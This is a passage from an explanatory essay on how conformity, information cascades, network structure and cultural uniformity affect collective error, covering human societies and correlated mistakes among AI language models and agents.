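chance of settling on the right answer = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

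When p is 0.6, this is 63%. About 37% of groups settle on the wrong answer.

A single person acting on a hunch would be right 60% of the time, so a thousand people who watch one another do barely better than one person alone. If 101 people kept their hunches to themselves until they voted, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

If everyone followed their own hunch, about 40% of people in every town would be wrong. If they copy each other in a cascade, almost nobody is wrong in 63% of towns and almost everybody is wrong in the rest. Copying here makes people with different evidence right or wrong together, as identical minds would be, and it might do the same to a varied panel of AI agents.

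The order in which people decide matters a great deal. If the first person is even slightly better informed than the others, the second will defer at once, and the whole population will follow the first person's hunch. If the first person is slightly worse informed, the second will use their own hunch, which gives everyone after them more evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it might be best for the best-informed people to decide last, but they find it hard to see how that order would arise by itself. They advise anyone introducing a useful innovation to persuade early community leaders, which would also help someone spreading a false rumour.

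### Why cascades break

A cascade is easy to break, and often wrong, because it contains only the evidence of those who chose before it began, however many people join it. In the example, the third person follows the first two despite a contrary hunch because the odds favour their choice by 53 to 47. The millionth person faces the same odds. A public announcement against the cascade, even from a source that is right only 54% of the time, would lead people with contrary hunches to act on them again, and their choices would then start to inform others.

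A small amount of public information can therefore do a lot of good. When private signals are right 75% of the time, 81% of populations are in the right cascade by the thousandth person. If public signals as reliable as the private ones arrive at an average rate of one per thousand people, that rises to 86%, and at ten per thousand it rises to 98%. But information released before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off if it is unreliable, because it may make early people's choices less revealing to those who decide later.

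Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. None grew it in 1945, 60% did by 1947, and only 3% did in 1949, after the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. Nobody recorded the growers' private opinions, so we can't tell whether the growers had been ignoring those opinions.

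Other kinds of conformity get stronger as they spread. If people punish dissent, or if everybody gains by doing what others do, each new adopter gives the rest another reason to stay. The players naming faces were in this situation. Anyone trying to correct a widespread false belief would therefore first want to know why people go along with it. A good leaflet might end a rumour that people believe only because others seem to, but it would do much less against one that nobody dares to contradict.

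### Cascades in the laboratory

In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory with two urns containing different mixtures of balls. They chose an urn at random and privately showed each player one ball from it. The players then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, so later players heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the run of guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

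This showed that people will sometimes abandon their own evidence, but not why they do it. Huck and Oechssler (1999) ran another experiment to test whether players weigh the evidence as the theory assumes, and found little sign that they do. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better.

If that is how people behave, the 37% figure is probably too high for real groups. People who favour their own evidence reveal it through their choices, which gives those after them more information and makes it more likely that someone will break a wrong cascade. Experience may also matter, since market professionals entered fewer wrong cascades than students did in a similar test. Anderson and Holt also used queues of six people, which can show a cascade starting but not whether it would last to the hundredth person.

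The theory has nevertheless held up as an account of what goes wrong when people see others' actions but not the reasons behind them. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) reviewed three decades of models and again associated cascades with inaccurate decisions and fragile mass behaviour. In the original model, these problems would largely disappear if people could see each other's private signals as well as their choices. They could then take every signal into account, even when the person who received it had acted against it, and enough contrary evidence would change their behaviour.

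### Copying whatever is common

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves, described a simpler kind of conformity in 1985. In it, people favour whatever is common, without reasoning about evidence or waiting for a fixed number of others to go first.

Suppose each newcomer looks at three people chosen at random. If one of the three holds an idea, a newcomer with no bias would adopt it one time in three. A conformist adopts it with the lower probability (1 − D)/3, where D is the strength of conformity and runs from 0 to 1. If two of the three hold it, the conformist adopts it with the higher probability (2 + D)/3. If all three agree, so does the newcomer. Averaging over every possible trio, an idea held by a share p of the population will be held in the next round by

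p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last bracket is negative when p is below a half and positive when p is above a half. With D at 0.5, an idea held by 10% of people falls to 6.4% in one round and to under 1% after five. An idea held by 60% rises to 62.4% in one round and passes 90% by the eighth. This kind of conformity keeps out nearly every new idea, true or false, and protects nearly every established one. A false rumour that starts with one household in a conformist town will usually die out, but if most of the town already believes the rumour, a correction will usually die out too.

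An attractive idea can overcome this resistance. Suppose an idea's inherent appeal adds sp(1 − p) to its share in each round. When the idea is rare, it will grow only if s is greater than D. If s is 0.2 and D is 0.5, the idea dies out if it starts below 30% of the population and takes over if it starts above. Stronger conformity raises the starting share an idea needs and makes the idea harder to remove once it has spread. The committed-minority experiment had a similar result, although the confederates there succeeded by refusing to give in, and the name they promoted had no special appeal.

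Copying the majority also exaggerates whatever tendency people have when they judge alone. If five people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority of them will be right 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time. Conformity therefore helps on questions where people's own judgement is better than chance, and hurts where most of them share a mistaken bias. A town whose people already distrust drug companies would do worse by copying each other than by thinking separately.

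### When the old idea stops being true

A conformist population may get into trouble by holding on to an old idea for too long, even without a new one. Hal Whitehead and Pete Richerson published a model of this in 2009, and Jones (2009) described it for Nature News in *Conformists may kill civilizations*.

The people in the model can learn from their own experience or copy others, which is easier. In earlier models, evolution settled on a healthy mixture of the two. Whitehead and Richerson instead assumed that most changes in the environment are small and a few are very large, a pattern known as red noise, which they consider typical of many historical records. During the long quiet periods, copying does better, so people who work things out for themselves become rare or disappear. Behaviour then stops tracking the environment, but nobody notices because the old habits still work well enough.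 When a big change comes, too few people are left who could discover a new way of living, and the population shrinks or dies out.

Conformity makes this outcome more likely in the model, but any kind of copying can replace independent learning if it is easy enough. The danger is lower in large populations and when learning for oneself is easier. It is much lower when people copy those who are visibly doing well instead of the majority, because successful people's habits fit the new conditions.

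The historical evidence is thin. Whitehead and Richerson suggest that their model may help explain the collapse of Maya civilisation and the disappearance of the Norse settlers in Greenland, who kept to Scandinavian ways as the climate worsened. Both societies faced severe environmental pressures, and nobody can measure how much their members copied one another. The biologist Luke Rendell found the idea plausible but told Jones that researchers lacked the data on human behaviour to test such models.

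Kandler and Laland (2013), in *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists*, found through modelling that much of a population relies on learning from others even in highly unstable environments. The stronger the conformity, the fewer people conformed. In the more unstable environments, populations with greater cultural diversity adapted better. This suggests that widespread copying need not stop a population from adapting if people have enough different things to copy.

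### Who can see whom

People respond to the part of a population they can see, such as their own contacts. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) linked people at random and assumed that each adopts an idea once a certain fraction of their contacts have. If that fraction is 18%, someone with five contacts will adopt after one of them does, because one in five is 20%, but someone with six contacts will not, because one in six is about 17%. Watts called people whom a single contact can sway "vulnerable". One adopter can set off a very large cascade only if the vulnerable people form a connected cluster that runs through the network.

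Such cascades need a moderate number of links. If people have fewer than about one contact each on average, the network is split into separate fragments and no idea spreads far. More links let an idea reach more people, but they also make each adopter a smaller share of any one person's contacts. With slightly more than six contacts each, almost everybody has too many to be swayed by one. There were no large cascades beyond this upper limit. In 1,000 trials near it, Watts saw only one, which took over the entire network.

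The rare cascade grows so large because the dense links that usually stop an idea begin to help it spread. Once the few vulnerable people have adopted it, others may have two or three adopters among their contacts, which is enough to persuade them too. In a network close to the limit, hundreds of rumours may die out before one that looks no different spreads to everyone. So a long record of resisting bad ideas is weak evidence that a closely connected population is safe.

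In Watts's model, people adopt an idea once a large enough fraction of their contacts have, so every contact who has not adopted it counts against it. If people instead respond to a number, and believe a story once three friends have told it to them, however many others have never mentioned it, extra links can only help it spread. Dense links therefore protect a population only if people notice others who have not adopted the idea, such as those still taking their tablets.

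In this model, differences in people's thresholds make large cascades possible in more networks, as in Granovetter's riot example, but differences in how many contacts people have make large cascades less likely. People who are easily swayed because of a low threshold may have many contacts to pass the idea to, while those who are easily swayed because they have only two contacts can't pass it far. However, in a network where a few people have very many contacts, those people are much more likely than others to trigger a cascade. Unequal connections therefore protect a population better against an idea that starts with a random person than against one spread by an attacker who can choose where to begin.

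### Ideas that need more than one source

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguished between ideas that people will adopt from a single source and complex contagions, which people adopt only after meeting several adopters. Repeated contact with one adopter does not spread a complex contagion. You might catch a cold after meeting the same sick person five times, but if you will join a strike only when two friends have joined, five requests from one friend won't persuade you.

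People may want several sources because a claim is hard to believe, because they fear looking foolish, because an action is useful only if others take part, or because excitement builds in company. A juicy rumour about the tablet could spread as a simple contagion. Giving up a prescribed medicine is a bigger step, and many people would probably want to see others do so first.

The difference changes what distant acquaintances do. Sociologists had long known that a few links between far-apart communities let news and disease spread much faster. Centola and Macy worked out what happens to complex contagions by arranging people in a ring in which each knows the two nearest people on either side. To carry a simple contagion across the ring, one long link is enough. If people need a number a of sources, the shortcut must contain at least

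a(a + 1) / 2

links between the same two neighbourhoods. That means three links when people need two sources and six when they need three. Random links will hardly ever line up like this. And if people give up local friends to make distant ones, as they do in this model, the local chain that was carrying the idea can break.

Centola and Macy then simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours, and replaced a growing share of the local links with random ones. A few random links made little difference to complex contagions, and a moderate number could speed up those that needed few sources. Complex contagions spread in nearly every trial until the share of random links passed a critical point, where they suddenly stopped spreading at all. Simple contagions spread even when all the links were random.

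Centola later tested the idea on 1,528 people who had joined an online health community. In groups where people's contacts also knew one another, about 54% took up a new health forum, compared with about 38% in groups with random contacts. The behaviour spread more slowly through random contacts but did not stop, as it would have if everyone had needed at least two sources.

A rumour might therefore reach every household in a country, while only some close-knit villages act on it. Conformist copying can also make an idea take hold in some places and not others. Copying would eliminate an idea held by 10% of a nation if its holders were evenly spread, but if they make up 60% of one valley, copying will entrench it there. Such clustering makes it easier for a demanding idea to take over a community but harder for it to spread to everyone.

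### What one dissenter changes

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which the psychologist Solomon Asch measured how far people will go along with a group that is plainly wrong. Members of a group looked at a line and said which of three others matched it in length. All but one were confederates, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. *Conformity*, a summary from FORRT, a group that promotes open research, reports that 75% of participants gave the group's wrong answer at least once and that participants gave it 32% of the time overall, so most answers were still correct.

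When one confederate gave the right answer, conformity fell to 5%. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016), a teaching guide to the experiments, describes a version in which this confederate answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. Participants went back to conforming about a third of the time. In another version the confederate left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, and conformity rose less. Participants seem to have kept some of their independence when their ally left without changing sides.

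Even a dissenter who was wrong reduced conformity. In another variation, one confederate gave an answer that was more wrong than the majority's, and Themantic Education reports that conformity dropped to 9%. Much of the pressure to conform evidently came from unanimity. If everyone in a town appears to believe the rumour, that consensus may therefore be much easier to break than the number of believers suggests, and a doubter with a wrong theory of their own might help nearly as much as the pharmacist.

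But Asch's participants could see the lines. The dissenter made it easier for them to say what they saw, without giving them any new evidence. Few people can check the condition of their own kidneys, and someone who sincerely believes that the tablet is harmful isn't hiding a different opinion that a dissenter could encourage them to voice. A lone dissenter should help most where people go along in public but doubt in private, and least where everyone in the population believes the same thing.

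## Are uniform human societies easier to mislead?

Researchers can isolate one kind of likeness in a model or short experiment, but real societies mix several. Cultural uniformity means people hold similar values. Strict norms mean anyone who breaks the rules can expect disapproval or punishment. High trust means people believe what their newspapers, scientists or officials tell them. These don't always go together. A village may enforce a dress code while its people disagree about religion and politics, and the people of a mixed city may all trust the same broadcaster.

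Cultural uniformity is a form of homogeneity, but strict norms and trust in one source are not. Strict norms pressure people to conform, and trust in one source exposes people to the same mistakes even if they have little else in common.

### Countries with strict norms

The psychologist Michele Gelfand calls a culture "tight" if it has strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and "loose" if it has weak norms and more tolerance. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011) surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations. Respondents rated statements about their own country, such as that people there almost always comply with social norms. Tightness scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with the United States at 5.1.

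Tight nations tended to have a history of dense population, scarce food, natural disasters, disease and conflict with neighbours. Gelfand argues that such threats make coordination more valuable, so societies that face them develop stricter rules. Tight nations were also more likely to have autocratic governments and restricted media, and fewer of their people signed petitions or joined demonstrations. If Asch's experimental results apply to whole societies, having few visible dissenters should make a false consensus harder to break.

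The COVID-19 pandemic seemed to show the opposite. *The relationship between cultural tightness–looseness and COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Gelfand, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) compared countries' records up to October 2020, adjusting for differences such as under-reporting, demographics and climate. Tight nations had an estimated 1,428 cases and 21 deaths per million people, compared with an estimated 7,132 cases and 183 deaths in loose nations.

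It is unclear whether uniformity protected these countries. In *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity*, Callaghan (2026) found that strict norms went with fewer cases and deaths before vaccines arrived, after adjustment for income, age, democracy and other differences, but that uniformity had no reliable link with either. Callaghan measured uniformity with an index by the psychologist Irem Uz, based on how widely people's answers to surveys of values vary within a country. Stricter countries tended to be more uniform, but the correlation was only about 0.5, so many countries were noticeably stricter than they were uniform, or the reverse.

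Callaghan concludes that clear and enforced rules mattered more than thinking alike. The figures only partly support this. Typical differences between countries in uniformity and in strictness were associated with similar differences in cases, but the estimate for uniformity was less precise. The study therefore doesn't rule out that uniformity also helped, and nothing in it suggests that uniform countries did worse.

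These results are better evidence about obedience than about resistance to false ideas. Before vaccines, keeping people apart was one of the few ways to slow the virus, so countries whose people followed the rules did better. *The Association Between Cultural Tightness and COVID-19 Vaccine Confidence From 28 Countries* comes a little closer to measuring belief, and found more confidence in the vaccines where norms were tighter. But the authorities gave good advice there too. If a health ministry wrongly endorsed the rumour about the blood-pressure tablet, the same readiness to follow official advice would presumably make more people stop taking it.

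*The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness* (2025) questions whether the scale, which relies on people's general impressions of their compatriots, is a valid measure of culture. It points out that a society can be tight in one area and loose in another. A country that is strict about family duties, for example, may not be strict about which rumours people repeat. The paper also argues that much of what the scale measures is the difference between individualist and collectivist societies.

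### Trust and disinformation

Research on disinformation, meaning false information spread deliberately, addresses this question more directly. In *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020) compared 18 Western democracies on seven conditions that earlier research had linked to disinformation. They expected disinformation to be more successful in countries with a polarised society, populist politicians, low trust in the news, weak public broadcasting, fragmented audiences, heavy social media use and a large advertising market.

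Humprecht and colleagues found favourable conditions in Canada and most of northern and western Europe, and judged this group the most resilient to disinformation. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a more polarised group. The United States was in a group of its own, with low trust, fragmented audiences and a very large market for invented stories.

The countries with more consensus did better in this grouping, but that doesn't show that uniform societies are harder to mislead, because the groups reflect the seven conditions themselves. They show where disinformation should have less success, not where it did. To test the prediction, Humprecht and colleagues used a survey that asked people whether they had come across completely made-up stories in the past week. The seven conditions accounted for 83% of the variation between countries. Trust in the news, social media use and market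 size had clear effects, but the effects of polarisation and shared news sources, the two conditions most relevant to uniformity, were the opposite of those predicted.

People who believe a made-up story won't report having seen one, which is a serious flaw in the survey question, as Humprecht and colleagues acknowledge. On this measure, a country where everyone believed the same lie would look perfectly resilient. When they instead used experts' ratings of disinformation from governments and parties, polarisation and shared news sources did relate to it in the expected directions, but the seven conditions together explained only 40% of the variation. Unless that figure already corrects for the number of conditions, seven sets of random numbers would explain about as much, on average, among 18 countries.

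*Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories and Misinformation About COVID-19* (2021) avoids the flaw by asking people what they believed. Belief in misinformation was lowest in Belgium, Canada and New Zealand, and highest in the Philippines, Hong Kong and the United States. This broadly fits the grouping, although people in England believed more misinformation than people elsewhere in the consensual group. Strict norms do not seem to explain the pattern. On Gelfand's scale, where higher scores mean stricter norms, Belgium and the United States score similarly (5.6 and 5.1), and New Zealand scores lower than either. Norway (9.5) and the Netherlands (3.3) are both in Humprecht's resilient group.

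Trust may matter more, but its value depends on whether the people trusted deserve it. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* (2025) applied the same framework to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. Around 2020, Poland had the highest trust in the media of the four, which the original framework would count as a strength. But Poland's ruling party had turned the state broadcaster into a mouthpiece, and the Hungarian government's allies controlled most of the country's media. After adding a measure of political control over the media, the researchers concluded that high trust in politically controlled media makes a society more vulnerable.

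The effect of a shared audience also depends on who controls the channel. The most popular news sources in Hungary and Poland were broadcasters critical of the government, so having millions of people watch the same channel helped keep an alternative to the government's account in circulation. If the government had taken over those channels, their large audiences would have made it easier to mislead the public.

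Evidence about individuals is similarly mixed. *Trust in institutions and misinformation susceptibility both independently explain vaccine skepticism*, a Dutch study, found that people who trusted political and health institutions were somewhat better at telling true claims from false ones. In spring 2020, researchers showed false posts to about 7,000 social media users in six countries and asked whether they would like, share or comment on them. General trust in the news made little difference except in Belgium, where people with more of it were less willing to spread the posts. In Britain and the United States, however, people who trusted the government were more willing to spread them.

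### Why comparing countries settles so little

The studies compare only a few dozen countries, which differ in hundreds of ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one difference. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so they are not fully independent evidence. Gelfand warns that strict norms and autocratic institutions probably reinforce each other. Her samples were not nationally representative, because about half the respondents were students and, in most countries, respondents came from one or two cities.

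A pattern among countries need not hold among the people in them. If people in high-trust countries believe fewer falsehoods, the reason could be that their broadcasters tell fewer, and a trusting person might be as gullible as anyone else. For collectivism, however, *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs*, a review, reports the same pattern at both levels: more collectivist individuals, and people in more collectivist countries, tend to believe more in conspiracy theories. This gives some support to the idea that closely knit groups are easier to mislead, although loyalty to a group is different from similarity among its members.

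The main problem with these studies is that they compare average levels of belief, while uniformity mainly affects how much the share of believers varies from one idea to the next. Everyone in a uniform country might reject nineteen rumours and believe the twentieth. The country's average would look unremarkable, and a study of a single pandemic would probably miss the twentieth rumour. To detect this, researchers would have to track many falsehoods in each country and compare how much the share of believers varied.

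### Agreement in public, doubt in private

Uniformity is also hard to judge from the outside because people do not always say what they think. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wishes under social pressure. Someone who privately dislikes a government may hang its flag in the window because the neighbours have done so.

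Suppose ten people in a town privately doubt the tablet rumour, but their neighbours shun anyone who questions it. The doubters' discomfort at keeping quiet ranges from 1 to 10, with one person at each level. Each speaks out only if their discomfort exceeds the penalty for doing so, which starts at 11 and falls by one point for every doubter who has already spoken. Because nobody's discomfort is above 10, nobody speaks and the town looks unanimous.

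If the starting penalty drops to 9, perhaps because the rumour's fiercest defender moves away, the person whose discomfort is 10 speaks out. That lowers the penalty to 8, and the others follow one by one. Nobody's private opinion has changed, though an outsider would think the town had changed its mind overnight.

This works like Granovetter's riot, but Kuran also explains where the thresholds come from. They depend on how strongly people feel and what they risk, so a small change in either can set off a large reversal. Kuran used the idea to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 astonished nearly everyone, including the people who brought it about. He cited a survey from a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which about three quarters of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

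If Kuran is right, a society that looks uniform may contain a great deal of hidden variety, and people who seem to have accepted an idea may only be going along with it in public. Such a society could recover much faster than one whose people sincerely believe the idea. It is hard to distinguish the two from survey evidence, particularly in tight and autocratic countries, where people have most reason to hide their views. Support for a harmful idea can also surface suddenly if many people already hold it privately and are only waiting for others to say it first.

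Long silence may also turn false agreement into real agreement. Kuran argued that when nobody voices an objection in public, people gradually forget the arguments for it, and the next generation may never think of it.

### Hanson and the loss of separate cultures

Societies may also be growing more alike. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, believes this convergence has already damaged humanity's ability to discard harmful customs, a problem he calls "cultural drift". The interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, summarizes his view as "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it".

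According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of Hanson's 2024 talk, his argument starts from the claim that selection between species does more to produce useful adaptations than selection within them. Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. A firm can try a new way of making shoes without anyone else having to copy it, and go bankrupt if the method fails. But a few members of a society can't easily change its basic values, such as how much it honours parenthood, on their own. Finding out which values work requires many societies with different values, some of which must fail or start copying their neighbours.

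According to Hanson, both conditions have weakened. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his account of how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture among the world's elites. Meanwhile, peace, health and wealth have made it rare for a culture to die out. Values now change faster than before, but Hanson thinks activism and competition for status drive the change, with little regard for whether the new values help a society last. He regards differences in birth rates as the main selection pressure left, and these take centuries to have an effect.

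A uniform society can persist in a mistake without anyone deceiving it, because there is nobody outside it to show that it is wrong. If a harmful value takes hold in one of a thousand separate societies, the others can see the results and avoid it, but a single world culture would have no other society to compare itself with. The conformist populations in Whitehead and Richerson's model died out for a similar reason, having lost the people who might have discovered another way to live.

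The argument relies on an analogy with genetic drift that partly undercuts it. Random drift is weaker in large populations because chance events average out, so merging many small cultures into a large one should reduce this kind of drift. Hanson needs a cause other than chance to explain why values would change in harmful directions, and he proposes activism and status. But people also campaign to end customs that hurt them, so whether activism makes a society's values worse is an empirical question that the analogy can't answer.

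Critics also doubt that "drift" explains more than older ideas do. Falling birth rates, for example, may result more from contraception, or from what people reasonably want once they are richer, than from a breakdown of cultural evolution. Some critics find drift hard to distinguish from evolutionary mismatch, in which once-helpful traits become harmful because circumstances have changed.

Larger and better-connected societies have advantages too. *Paradox of diversity* argues that their members have more people to learn from and more ideas to combine, and that cultural diversity can either help or harm innovation. A merged world could therefore find good ideas sooner, even if it is worse at getting rid of bad ones. It is also unclear how far societies have merged. Gelfand's scores for Ukraine and Pakistan are far apart, though Hanson could reply that a survey of ordinary norms is weak evidence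 about elites.

### Whether AI is making people more alike

The merging Hanson describes took centuries. Some researchers worry that AI models could make people more alike much faster, since huge numbers of people now ask a few models for help with the same tasks.

In an early and influential experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some could request ideas from GPT-4, and others had no help. Readers rated the assisted stories as better on average, especially those by less creative writers, but the assisted stories were also more like one another.

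A single writing task with GPT-4, now an old model, proves little, but later studies mostly agree. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who did creative work with AI. They found a small but statistically significant loss of variety, which *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same studies, puts at 0.334 standard deviations. Roughly, a random result from people using AI would be less varied than a random result from people working without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

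In the PsyPost article *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the researchers said that the effect also appears outside the laboratory. They compared it to fixation, a well-known effect in which seeing an example narrows the ideas people have afterwards. A popular model can give similar examples to millions of people at once, far more than would see an ordinary example. A small effect could therefore matter a lot across a society, though the studies do not measure that directly.

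In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue that models reproduce the styles and ways of reasoning that dominate their training data, and that people who rely on the same models will converge on those patterns. The evidence is stronger for expression than for thought. A model that edits two people's prose may make their wording more alike without changing their opposing opinions.

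People become easier to mislead together only if their weaknesses become more alike, so that a false claim that convinces one person is more likely to convince the next. Similar opinions alone would not show this, because two people may trust the tablet for quite different reasons, and a rumour that undermines one reason may not affect the other.

Some experiments suggest that AI writing assistants can shift their users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a later survey of their own views. Someone who controlled a popular assistant could presumably push many people in the same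 direction, even if those people had little in common beforehand.

The influence can also be useful. In a 2024 experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4, which argued against it with evidence tailored to what each person had said. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and most of the drop lasted at least two months. A widely used assistant might therefore spread a correction as readily as a falsehood.

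Both experiments show that a model can change people's opinions, but neither shows that using one makes people more alike in which other claims they will believe. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to use a single assistant, a mixture of assistants or none for several months, then show everyone the same few dozen false claims from other sources. If sharing an assistant gave people the same weaknesses, the share of people who believed each claim would vary more from claim to claim in that group than in the other two, even if the average share were the same in all three.

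## Do AI models err together, and does mixing them help?

AI models are much easier to study than human societies. Unlike any two people, two copies of a model are exactly alike. Researchers can swap one copy for a model from another company, run the same agents alone and then together, and restart from the same point as often as they like. People may behave differently from models, though.

### Copies that never talk

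Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested groups of four copies of a model that could not communicate. Each copy had to decide whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if a third of its members took part. The instructions also contained a long identification number. The recent models GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to use this number instead of rolling dice, taking part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

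When each copy had its own random number, the groups did about as well as if their members had chosen independently. When all four copies had the same number, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. These groups missed their target so badly that they would have done better if nobody had ever taken part. Checking the average share taking part would not have revealed the problem, because it hardly changed. The correlation between the copies' choices was roughly 0.8 to 0.9, by the formula for identical minds.

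The copies agreed much more often than chance only when they had a common input to react to. With no number in the instructions, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance, because a model's answers are partly random. Telling each copy to choose at random and independently of the others helped only partly, and more than 60% of the groups with a common number were still unanimous.

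Models from different companies can also follow the same rule. On a set of 64 specially chosen numbers, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance. Models that used different rules agreed less. GPT-5.4 mini, from the same company as GPT-6 Sol, tended to check whether the number was divisible by three. Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups, but a group of GPT-6 Sol and Gemini models would probably have failed in much the same way as copies of a single model.

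### Wrong in the same way

Models that share an odd habit, such as choosing a number below a third, might still make different mistakes on ordinary questions. Kim and colleagues tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their scores on standard tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time on questions with four options and a ninth of the time on questions with ten. The more accurate models shared the most mistakes.

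In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues used a finer measure, comparing the probabilities that models gave to each possible answer, and again found more agreement than the models' accuracy would explain. Shared blind spots make it less useful to have one model check another's work. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues looked at requests with no single right answer and found that different models often gave responses with similar meanings.

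It is hard to say how much agreement between models is too much. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their results were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so their results would match 58% of the time. Now suppose that half the questions are easy, so that each model has a 90% chance of getting them right, and half are hard, so that each has a 50% chance. Even if the models are independent on every question, their results will match 66% of the time. The extra eight points come from differences in difficulty between questions, not from any similarity between the models.

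Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed that this matters a great deal in practice. They re-analysed two leaderboards, one with 72 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 451 models and 11,994 questions. Once they allowed for how hard each question was, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. One of these critics, Garg, also co-wrote the study of 350 models.

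But researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement among them almost disappeared, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. If every OpenAI model gets a question wrong, the question looks hard until another company's model gets it right. If every model on a leaderboard has the same blind spot, comparing them with one another cannot reveal it. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

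Their criticism is more about why models fail together than how often. If five models all miss the same dangerous drug interaction, the patient is in just as much danger even if the interaction was hard to spot. But the reason matters when choosing a remedy. Replacing one model with another will not help much if the question is hard for any reasoner, but if the models learned the same mistake from similar training data, a person or a model with different training might catch it. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right for the leaderboard of 72 models.

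### Which differences matter

Someone who wants models that fail separately could simply buy from different companies, but the results above suggest that this is a crude method. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better one. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, and compared each pair of models in two ways. One comparison was of meaning. The other used a file-compression program, which shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and C(xy) is the compressed length of responses x and y joined together, then

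distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

The distance is small if the patterns in one response help the program compress the other. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the order of the characters in every response and measured the distances again. They subtracted what the scrambled texts could explain, which removed the effects of length and letter frequency and kept those of order and structure. They treat what is left as a sign of how differently two models produce their answers, although they can only infer this from the text.

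The same models then answered ten unrelated sets of test questions. On all ten, pairs of models that were further apart on the compression measure gave the same wrong answer less often, even after controlling for the models' ability and for differences in meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes after controlling for the compression measure.

The average correlation was a modest −0.216. Squaring it suggests that the measure accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. Even so, the measure helped in choosing groups. Of the 501,942 possible groups of five from the 38 models, those most diverse on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

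This fits the experience with crops, where growers did well by choosing varieties that differed in their resistance to a particular disease. Differences that are easy to see may not be the ones that help.

### What discussion takes away

The models in these votes never saw each other's answers. Agents that work together usually see them, and discussion may remove whatever differences the agents started with. It is hard to tell how much of this loss is due to discussion, because an agent shown only its own earlier answers may also change its position.

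Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, dealt with this by running the same agents together and alone. Each discussion had 25 agents, all built on one of three small open models. Every agent had a job, such as nurse or accountant, and a starting position on abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move to the left, with equal numbers on each side. In the group version, the agents read other agents' arguments for ten rounds, while in the solo version each saw only its own previous argument. A different model rated the position of every text from −1 to +1. None of the questions had a correct answer, so the agents could not have agreed because they had found it.

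The variance of the agents' positions fell by 44% on average when they were alone. In groups it fell by 70% to 86%, depending on who could read whom. In 98 of 108 discussions, the group ended less varied than the same agents did alone.

Nearly all of the solo loss happened between the first and second rounds. Some of it may come from the set-up, since only the first round's instructions told agents to match their wording to the strength of their assigned position. But the solo and group versions began with the same first round, so this cannot easily explain the extra loss in groups. Fadel and colleagues point out that about two thirds of the groups' loss had also happened by the second round. By their figures, though, solo agents had lost nearly as much by then, so most of the loss caused by discussion came later.

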